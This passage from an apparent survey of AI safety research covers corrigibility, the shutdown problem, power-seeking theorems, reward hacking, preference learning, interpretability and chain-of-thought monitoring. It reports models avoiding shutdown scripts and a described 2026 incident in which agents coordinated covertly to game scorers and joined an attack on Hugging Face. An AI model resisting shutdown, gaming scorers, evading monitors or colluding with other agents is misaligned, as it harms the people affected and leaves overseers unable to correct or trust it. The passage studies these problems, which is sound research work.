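A year before the off-switch game, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues at MIRI argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that uncertainty about its goal would not be enough to make a system accept being switched off. They imagined a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist if its programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

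They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it. It must not deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must make sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too. To make the problem manageable, they studied a single shutdown button and listed five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
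- It does not try to prevent this.
- It does not press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down removes its incentive to interfere with the shutdown button only if the reward exactly matches the value it expects from continuing to operate. Suppose that value is 100. If the reward is 10, the agent gains by blocking the button. If the reward is 200, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving dangerously. Even a reward of 100 works only until the value of continuing to operate changes.

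Stuart Armstrong of Oxford proposed a way to keep the two values equal, called utility indifference. Let N be the value of normal operation and S the value of shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets N. If someone does, it gets S + f, where the correction f depends on the agent's earlier action a:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

E means the expected value. The correction gives the agent whatever it would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press.

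Soares and colleagues proved that this scheme fails in two ways. First, an agent that writes software for construction machinery won't spend any time making the machines obey the button, because the correction makes up for any loss when they don't stop. Second, the agent acts as if it could change how a coin lands. Suppose heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has landed heads in every case where the button isn't pressed. Under the formula, the plan is then worth 10, so the agent builds the arm even though it has no effect on the toss.

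Soares and colleagues left the problem of making an AI system accept correction "wide-open". *Human Control* (2023) describes a later version of the indifference approach, causal indifference, which gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building agents that disobey. But the paper also reports that no algorithm yet makes a system accept correction across plausible toy examples.

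A newer approach removes the agent's preference between short and long lives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button lengthened the game. The agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Having no preference lowers performance. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields 100, an agent with no preference averages 50.5 coins, while one that always takes the long game gets 100.

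### Logical induction

Most of these models assume that an agent instantly knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent does. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the trillion-trillionth digit of pi could sensibly give each possible digit a 10% chance. But ordinary probability theory requires giving the correct digit a 100% chance, because the definition of pi determines it.

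In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for that statement. The traders are simple computer programs that look for patterns in the prices. Each day the algorithm sets prices so that no trader able to run in reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, suppose one in ten digits of a sequence is a seven. If the price of "this digit is a seven" stayed at 30 cents, a simple program could make money forever by selling shares on each digit. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless the algorithm finds a real pattern in the digits.

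Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probabilities converge, become consistent with one another, and reflect patterns long before proofs are available. The algorithm can also form reasonable beliefs about its own future beliefs. This matters for safety because an AI system that designs a more capable successor can't work through all the successor's reasoning in advance, so it needs justified beliefs about calculations it has not done.

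Unlike AIXI, the algorithm is computable, but it is far too slow to use. Its guarantees apply in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. The algorithm also deals only with belief, so a designer would still have to specify what the agent should do and value.

### The power-seeking theorem

Researchers had already argued that most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues made this claim precise.

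Suppose an agent can either switch off for good or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different final state. If each of the four final states, including "off", gets a random reward drawn in the same way, "off" has the highest reward a quarter of the time, so staying on is the best policy for 75% of the possible reward functions. With 99 doors, staying on is best for 99% of them.

The theorem extends this reasoning to larger environments by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes "off" the best choice, exchanging the reward for "off" with the reward behind one of the doors produces a new function that makes staying on the best choice. Each door allows another exchange, so reward functions that favour keeping options open outnumber those that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues defined power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from its current state, and found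 that for most reward functions the best policy tends to seek it.

The theorem is about the number of goals, and training doesn't pick goals at random. It also describes perfect policies in a known environment with a limited number of states. Turner later thought people had read too much into it. He argued in 2022 that training by reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues reward, and later wrote that he fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper. He still defended a follow-up with Prasad Tadepalli, which replaced perfect optimisation with the weaker assumption that small changes can redirect a decision-making process towards different goals.

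In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of Google DeepMind tried to connect the theorem with training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it perform perfectly in training. Nearly all such functions can favour avoiding shutdown in new situations. Thorstad objects that this assumption rules out generalisation. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. His objection is convincing for ordinary cases, but it doesn't show what a model will do in situations very unlike its training.

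### Research agendas

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists the main problems in MIRI's agent foundations research programme: realistic models of the world, decision theory, uncertainty about logic, and reasoning about more capable successors. It puts corrigibility under a separate heading, for designs that tolerate error. Nanda explains in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* that MIRI works on such abstract problems because researchers are still confused about what intelligence, alignment and values mean, so more practical work could be wasted. MIRI calls the attempt to clear up this confusion "deconfusion".

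In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders had come to think that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted an international agreement to stop the development of the most advanced AI. The agent foundations team left later that year. The change reflects MIRI's view of the time available more than any problem with the theorems, which nobody had refuted. But it is still evidence about the programme's prospects, because the people at MIRI knew the programme best.

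In *The Plan* (2021), independent researcher John Wentworth argues that MIRI asked the wrong questions by trying to design an AI system with particular guarantees instead of studying agents in general, including bacteria, cats, companies and neural networks. He wanted a theory that could determine whether a bacterium has goals, or whether a trained network contains smaller agents. He thought that improving existing alignment methods step by step would not be enough, just as extending the range of gliders would never get anyone to the Moon.

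Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time, although his median forecast for human-level AI was only 10 to 15 years away. He expected alignment research to have a general roadmap and set of tools within about five years, possibly through a method for measuring the concepts inside a trained network. Nearly five years later, no such method is in general use. His original plan was to have an AI learn human values in full once researchers understood agency. He published updates in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the first postponed the choice of goal until researchers could read a network's internal concepts and see which goals those concepts could express.

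Much of his later work with David Lorell concerns natural latents, which are hidden quantities that different observers should all find useful. Suppose someone flips a bent coin 2,000 times. Anyone can estimate its bias from either half of the flips, and once the bias is known, one half reveals nothing more about the other. The bias is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell have proved a theorem about two agents that make the same predictions. If the second agent's concepts fully explain how the parts of the data are related, a natural latent in the first agent's model has a counterpart in the second's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. If human concepts such as "tree" or "person" met these conditions, researchers would have a reason to expect them in very different AI systems, but nobody has shown that the concepts most important for safety meet them.

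Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, published in 2018 and revised in 2023, starts from regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward the best policy would have gotten. A regret bound is a proof that regret stays below some limit. Most such proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, which can't be the case for an agent inside a world much larger than itself.

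With Alexander Appel, Kosoy developed an alternative in which the agent considers a range of probabilities and chooses the action whose worst-case expected value is highest. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Going out without an umbrella is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so the expected value could be as low as 4. Taking the umbrella is worth 7 either way, so the agent takes it. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a broad class of problems with this kind of uncertainty. Kosoy's long-term aim is an AI system with a proof that it will learn what its user wants and act on it. The results are still far from that goal, and from the methods developers use to train large networks.

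Another theorem from 2025 is more relevant to current disputes about AI design. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. An outsider can recover this model by observing which actions the agent chooses for different goals. The model becomes more accurate as the agent improves or handles longer goals. The theorem applies whatever the agent's internal design, but it assumes that the environment is fairly simple and that the agent can see its full state. If something similar is true in realistic settings, an LLM that reliably completes long tasks must contain a world model, whether or not its developers meant to build one.

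### Whether the theorems describe trained networks

The main objection to this research is that its theorems concern ideal agents, which developers don't build. Nobody writes down the goals of a trained network, and the network may not have goals that stay the same across situations.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, for example, has proved that under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. He compares this to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when told to. An AI system could likewise generally prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful. This reply requires a system that cares at least a little about what people want,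 so the dispute shifts from the theorem to whether training produces such a system.

Experiments give the objection some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A much stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. An agent protecting a fixed goal would not change its behaviour so much with the wording, so the results look more like confusion between two instructions, although 72% is a high rate after a direct request.

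Defenders of the theory reply that its purpose is to show researchers what to look for. The off-switch game suggests a test that needs no access to a model's internals. Experimenters could vary how confident a model is in its plan and how often its supervisor makes mistakes, and see whether the model stops deferring near the point the calculation predicts. The coin example suggests checking whether an agent ever arranges to be shut down only when things go badly. People might have thought of the first test without the mathematics, but they probably wouldn't have thought of the second.

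The negative results are the most useful part of this work so far. A safety scheme that fails for an ideal agent in a three-step model may still work for a weaker system that doesn't find the loophole, but the developers would then be relying on limitations they are working to remove. Positive results are harder to apply, because a proof's guarantee covers a real system only if the system satisfies every assumption in the proof.

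### What would count as success

Shannon's theorem about unbreakable codes has lasted because its users can meet its conditions. A successful theory of agents would have conditions that engineers could check in a trained network or enforce during training. "The agent maximises expected utility" does not yet qualify, because nobody knows how to inspect a large network and tell how close the statement is to being true.

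The theory should also make correct predictions about systems that were not studied in developing it. For example, a theorem would be convincing if it correctly predicted, before any experiment, when an LLM and a robot planner would each resist correction. A theorem that worked only for LLMs would still be valuable, but it would not be a general theory of agents.

For corrigibility, a smaller success would be an algorithm that meets all five shutdown requirements in the existing toy problems without giving up much performance. If researchers can't find one after more than a decade, they have little reason to trust informal claims that a much more complicated system is corrigible.

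No theory can supply a safety test that works for every possible agent, because Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will always behave safely. Researchers can still check a program's behaviour over a limited number of steps, or restrict themselves to designs whose safety can be proved.

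## Safety research on present systems and whether it carries over

Most safety researchers experiment on existing systems instead of proving theorems about ideal agents. They can see whether a method works on those systems, but human-level AI may have a different design. Several lines of this research began in 2016 or 2017, before the first GPT model, so researchers can now check how much of the early work still holds.

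### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who later led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, argued that human-level AI might arrive without any new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would add computing power to the kinds of learning algorithm they already had and fill in the details. He called such a system prosaic AGI and put the chance of building one at more than 10%.

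People who want safety research to wait usually expect researchers to learn something important on the way to human-level AI. If human-level AI is built with present methods, researchers would learn mostly details, such as which network design works best. Christiano thought that having the finished system might make safety work several times more efficient, but that researchers who had no ideas before would still have none. If they can't do useful work on present methods now, they will probably still be stuck when human-level AI arrives, and they will have much less time.

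He also put a limit on how much researchers can gain by waiting to learn the details of the design. Suppose there are three possible designs, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each needs completely different safety work. A team that starts on the most likely design now has a 50% chance that its work will be relevant. Knowing the design in advance would raise that to 100%, so it would at most double the value of an hour's work. In general, knowing the design multiplies the value by at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. The limit is less reassuring if p is very small, as it would be for someone who thinks the right design is probably one nobody has imagined.

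Christiano thought work on aligning prosaic AGI was worth doing even if it failed. If the problem turned out to be easy, researchers could solve it and move on. If it turned out to be impossible, companies would need to know before they built such a system, because they couldn't catch up on safety afterwards and would have to agree to hold back.

His 10% estimate looks cautious now that present methods are the leading candidate for reaching human-level AI, although nobody has shown that they will be enough. The weakest part of his argument is the claim that alignment proposals depend very little on details such as the network's architecture. Some proposals do depend on such details, and at least one important method depends heavily on the architecture.

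### Google DeepMind's plan and its assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Under the plan, developers guard against misaligned AI by trying to train a model that pursues the intended goals, and by monitoring it and restricting its access in case the training fails. Much of the plan relies on amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers.

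The plan depends on five assumptions. Shah and colleagues explain what would happen if the first or last were false. The table's consequences for the other three follow from how the plan uses them.

| Assumption | What the plan builds on it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The current approach to AI stays dominant | Oversight and training for systems that learn | If progress stalls, much of the research matters less, but so does the danger. If a new approach takes over, many of the plans no longer fit. |
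| AI abilities don't stop at human level | AI helps people to supervise AI | People could do more of the supervision themselves |
| Timing is uncertain, and powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Methods that developers can add quickly to existing training | Slower research with stronger guarantees would deserve more of the money |
| Automated research may speed up progress | AI takes on more of the safety work | People would have longer to notice and fix problems |
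| Abilities don't jump when computing power and research effort grow gradually | Testing the plan on each generation of models | Tests on one generation could miss a major problem in the next |

The first assumption is broader than it sounds, because Shah and colleagues use "the current approach" to mean learning and search that improve with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. This includes LLMs, systems like AlphaZero and, arguably, LeCun's world models. A change of design can therefore make a particular safety method useless even if the assumption remains true.

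Shah and colleagues also postpone work on some risks until there is more evidence. One is goal drift, in which a system learns new concepts while in use and its goals change as a result. They thought this unlikely soon, partly because models were poor at learning new skills from their input. As evidence they cited the ARC puzzles, which were easy for people and hard for AI. Eighteen months later GPT-6 Astra had mastered most of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. This removes part of the reason for waiting, though it doesn't show that the model's goals drift. Their plan calls for researchers to keep measuring this ability so that they notice when the risk becomes more plausible.

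### What it means to carry over

Suppose researchers establish a result on systems of one design. The result carries over to a second design if it is also true of systems of that design, with no change except to routine settings such as the size of the network. Four kinds of result can pass or fail this test separately:

- A problem carries over if the new system can fail in the same way for the same reason.
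- A method carries over if the same procedure still reduces the failure.
- A measurement carries over if the same test still detects the failure and a given score still means the same thing.
- A trained community carries over if people who learned on the old design make faster progress on the new one than newcomers do.

When a new disease appears, thermometers still work and doctors still know how to run a trial, even if none of the old drugs help.

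A safeguard that carries over to a new design may still fail on a more capable system. In an agenda of eight research areas, Jessica Taylor and her colleagues at MIRI (2016) rejected any solution that works only because the system doesn't know some fact it could discover, or hasn't thought of a particular strategy. Such a safeguard can fail on a more capable model of the same design.

The history below covers a real change in design, from small networks that played games or classified images to transformers that write text and use tools. But all of these are neural networks trained by gradient descent. The history is therefore fair evidence on whether safety research on LLMs would carry over to another kind of neural network, and very weak evidence for symbolic programs or brain emulations.

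### Reward hacking

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to move the discussion of AI accidents away from speculation about superintelligence and towards problems that researchers could test at once. They chose five, and illustrated each with a robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
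- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to decide what to throw away, although people can check only a few of its decisions.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits it learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

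Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a case of reward hacking by an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

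This explanation does not depend on the kind of network that steers the boat. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, defines a score as hackable if some change in behaviour can raise the score while lowering the true value of the result. It shows that if an agent can mix its strategies at random, every score that varies is hackable unless it ranks all possible behaviour exactly as the true value does.

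Suppose three strategies have true values of 0, 5 and 10 and scores of 0, 9 and 10. The score ranks them correctly, but raising the score can still lower the true value. An agent that uses the best strategy 60% of the time and the worst the other 40% averages 6 on both measures. If it switches to always using the middle strategy, its score rises to 9 and the true value falls to 5.

In July 2026 reward hacking led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether AI can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models' safeguards were reduced at the time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

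In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass without doing the task as intended. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report.

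Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Earlier training had also rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate software without seeing it, but got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded for it. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident.

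Reward hacking has carried over almost unchanged, and the 2016 definition still fits. OpenAI's technical report points back to the company's earlier work on the boat and states that all current frontier LLMs show reward hacking. Investigators recognized what they were seeing, so the research community carried over too, at least in that sense.

The remedies have done less well. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that agents could learn by imitating people, because most people would try to finish the race. LLMs begin by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, and they still learn to cheat if reinforcement learning rewards it. OpenAI also suggested human feedback, which works only when the person giving it can tell that the system is cheating. Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem, but to study the recent cases OpenAI had to review millions of records of its agents' work. OpenAI says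 it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen, but that others still get through as models and tasks become more complex.

Laidlaw (2025) still opened *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the boat example. He proposed a newer remedy, which balances a higher score against staying close to some reference behaviour, and reported that it outperformed existing methods in realistic tests. But a system held close to familiar behaviour is less likely to find a good solution that nobody expected. Shah and colleagues describe the same trade-off.

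The 2016 examples also involved one agent acting alone. At Hugging Face, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and the group achieved things no single agent could have. A theory of reward hacking based on one agent and one score doesn't predict this.

### Learning from human preferences

Developers have pursued human feedback much further than the other remedies of 2016. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on tasks without giving them a reward function. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned from these choices to assign a reward to each moment of a clip. If the rewards in clips A and B add up to R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

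e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 73%. Software adjusts the predictor until its probabilities match the choices people made, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn the predicted reward. Meanwhile, people keep comparing new clips, though their choices cover less than 1% of what the agent does.

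People made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task, and most of the agents then did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and gave mixed results. The best-known demonstration used backflips, because people could recognise a good one but had no formula for it. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

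The researchers also found that feedback has to continue throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start, the agent sometimes hacked the learned reward. It learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally endlessly.

In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to a different kind of network and a different kind of task when it trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. People compared whole answers instead of clips, but the formula stayed the same. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In 2023 Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, over 250 times as many as the earlier work had used for an Atari game.

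Learning from preferences is still a standard part of training and is the clearest case of a safety method that has carried over. Some developers now train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward predictor, and many use an AI system to make some of the comparisons.

Some model outputs are now much harder to judge. Contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds per comparison, but only specialists can judge OpenAI's proof on Yang–Mills theory. When people can't tell which answer is right, they tend to choose the one that sounds right, and models trained on their choices learn to flatter and agree with them. The method therefore carries over to work that people can judge, and amplified oversight is meant to handle the rest.

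### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal activity. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a detailed study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found units that responded to curves at particular angles, and traced how later units combined simpler ones. One unit detected cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. To test their understanding, the team later set the parameters of some curve detectors by hand, and these detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

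They also found curve detectors in three other image networks with different architectures. This is direct evidence that findings can carry over from one network to another, though all of these networks learned from photographs. Other units were confusing. One responded to cat faces and cat legs but also to the fronts of cars, which have no obvious connection to cats.

Such mixed units turned out to be very common in language models, so researchers could no longer study a network one unit at a time. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. To recover the concepts, researchers trained a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It describes the activity x at some point in the model as a sum of fixed patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, each with a strength fᵢ that can't be negative. Training minimises

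‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises an inaccurate description. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets the balance. In 2024 Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted up to 34 million patterns, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One pattern represented the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in photographs. When researchers turned it up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

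Later work traced how such patterns affect one another. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a Claude model first activated a pattern for Texas and then one for Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, worked out how a model predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position along a curve, and compares that with the line width.

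The general approach carried over from images to text, and researchers moved with it, including Olah, who now leads this research at Anthropic. Many of the tools did not carry over. In image networks, researchers could see what a unit responds to by adjusting the pixels of a picture until the unit was as active as possible. This worked poorly for language models because text can't be adjusted in such small steps. Every new kind of network will probably need some new tools.

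Interpretability research has so far done more to help people understand models than to make them safer. Shah and colleagues called it "still quite nascent" in April 2025 and said that it had not yet enabled uses such as catching a misaligned model that tries to pass its tests. That year, Anthropic's researchers reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A DeepMind team found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler tool, the linear probe, which is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. Researchers introduced the linear probe for image networks in 2016, and it has carried over to language models very well, perhaps because it assumes so little about how the network works.

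### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers can more easily follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. A standard transformer passes each token through its layers once. To reason for longer than that allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Long reasoning therefore leaves a record in words, called a chain of thought, that people and monitoring software can check.

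The agents' written reasoning was very useful after the Hugging Face incident because they had been explicit about what they were trying to do. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called this reasoning one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

This record depends on the architecture, part of which OpenAI changed in Astra. Kahn (2026) explains the technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*. The network feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before producing any output. If a network has 80 layers and runs 20 of them five times, each token goes through 160 steps instead of 80, and none of the extra computation appears in words.

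Companies have strong reasons to use this technique. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping in Astra to keep the model's reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become more difficult, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about the precedent it might set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

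OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall. These results don't separate the effect of looping from those of greater ability and different training, so they neither confirm nor refute Pachocki's view. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

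A 2025 paper co-authored by Pachocki had already described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Of the four lines of research, this one carries over least. The method doesn't apply to a robot planner like V-JEPA 2, which compares numerical predictions, and it can become less effective from one language model to the next. The measurement has carried over better, since OpenAI's tests of how much can be learned from written reasoning worked on both models and revealed the decline. Looping also weakens another reason Shah and colleagues gave for postponing work on goal drift, that current architectures can do little step-by-step reasoning internally.

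### Early work that has found little use

Reward hacking and preference learning are well known partly because they stayed relevant, so they give too favourable a picture of early safety research. Work on negative side effects, for example, has had much less influence on how companies train AI.

Amodei and colleagues discussed penalising an agent for its impact on the world, and saw many of the difficulties themselves. If the penalty grows with any difference from the starting state, the agent will also try to stop other people from changing things. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They also considered penalising an agent's influence, measured by how many different outcomes it can bring about. By that measure, a button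 that cuts off power to a million homes gives an agent one bit of influence, the same as a light switch.

In the following years, researchers tested improved penalties in simple simulated worlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one test, from the AI Safety Gridworlds collection, in which an agent has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings in a way it can't undo. The penalties could work there because the simulated world has a short list of possible states, and software can calculate what would have happened without the agent. There is no such list for the environment of an LLM that edits files and sends emails. No leading developer is known to train its language models with such an impact penalty. Instead, the models have learned from text much of the common sense that the penalties were supposed to replace.

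Side effects remain a problem, since agents still delete files that nobody asked them to touch. Krakovna and Turner, who designed two of the best-known penalties for side effects, both went on to co-author DeepMind's plan with Shah.

Defences for image classifiers are a larger example. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Thousands of papers followed, many proposing defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and broke seven, six of them completely. Few of these methods help against a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules. But researchers did learn to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. In 2025 Carlini and others tested 12 defences for language models this way and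 broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

Amodei and colleagues listed their five problems in advance, which makes them a fairer sample than the famous successes. All five still occur in current systems, but few of the technical solutions their paper discussed have become standard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases and found that the technical vocabulary used to describe them covers many failures but leaves out social and organisational causes. On this record, work that identifies a general problem has a good chance of lasting, much better than work that proposes a particular fix.

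### Whether safety research speeds up AI development

Research on present systems can also speed up AI development by making the systems more useful, as preference learning did for ChatGPT. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that learning goals from people could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". Amodei and colleagues expected that understanding accidents better would make AI more useful. Dario Amodei, a co-author of both papers, now runs Anthropic, one of the companies competing to build the most capable models. Researchers trained on present systems can therefore work on capabilities as well as safety, even after designs change.

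The usual reply is that research should be judged by the balance between the two effects. In *AI alignment topics*, a note for people seeking research funding, Christiano asked for "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. Suppose that human-level AI is eight years away and safety researchers need ten years to prepare, so they will be 24 months late. A project that saves them 12 months of work and brings human-level AI forward by three months leaves them 15 months late. One that saves them three months and brings human-level AI forward by six leaves them 27 months late.

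Nobody can measure either number with any confidence, and the second depends on what other people would have done. Companies might have found preference learning anyway, and the earlier work on human ratings that Christiano and colleagues cite makes this more likely. In that case, their paper brought chatbots forward by perhaps a year or two and gave safety researchers real systems to study sooner. If nobody else would have found it for a long time, the paper did more for safety and much more to speed up development.

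The objection is strongest for methods that make a model follow instructions better, and weak for interpretability, which has had little commercial use so far. Monitoring mostly adds expense. OpenAI now checks for misalignment whenever people outside the company use Astra with tools, and says this takes a significant amount of computing power.

Companies readily adopt a safety method when it improves their products, as preference learning did. Methods that only protect people spread more slowly, because a company has to accept the cost or a government has to require them. A researcher who avoids all work with commercial value will therefore do less to speed up AI, but may produce results that no developer uses.

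## Designs proposed because they would be safer

Safety researchers can also try to change which design developers build. This strategy has four premises:

1. More than one design could lead to human-level AI.
2. The designs differ in how safe they are.
3. Researchers and funders can influence which one developers choose.
4. The safer design will be ready early enough to matter.

All four have to be true. Someone who gave each an independent 60% chance would give the strategy about a 13% chance of working.

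### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He thought people can rarely stop a useful technology permanently but can often change the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, this means developing vaccines and sensors before more people can make biological weapons. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned this into a general principle. He also conjectured that if science continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible.

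That conjecture makes the principle harder to apply to AI designs. A vaccine still protects people after someone has made the weapon, but a safe AI system doesn't automatically protect anyone from an unsafe one that another company builds later. The safer design also has to protect people from unsafe ones, or be good enough that nobody wants them.

Bostrom also warned that work on one technology can bring a different one closer. Engineers funded to work on brain emulation, for instance, might learn enough about the brain to build AI that borrows some of its methods, long before anyone could emulate a whole brain. Such a system might be less safe than either an emulation or conventional AI.

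The history of nuclear power suggests that a funder can influence the choice of design. In the early 1950s the US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, and the civilian industry adopted the design because companies already had experience with it. Most of the world's reactors still use ordinary water. But the Navy chose before there was a civilian industry, whereas AI companies already have experience with LLMs, and most AI funding already goes to LLMs.

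### Scientist AI

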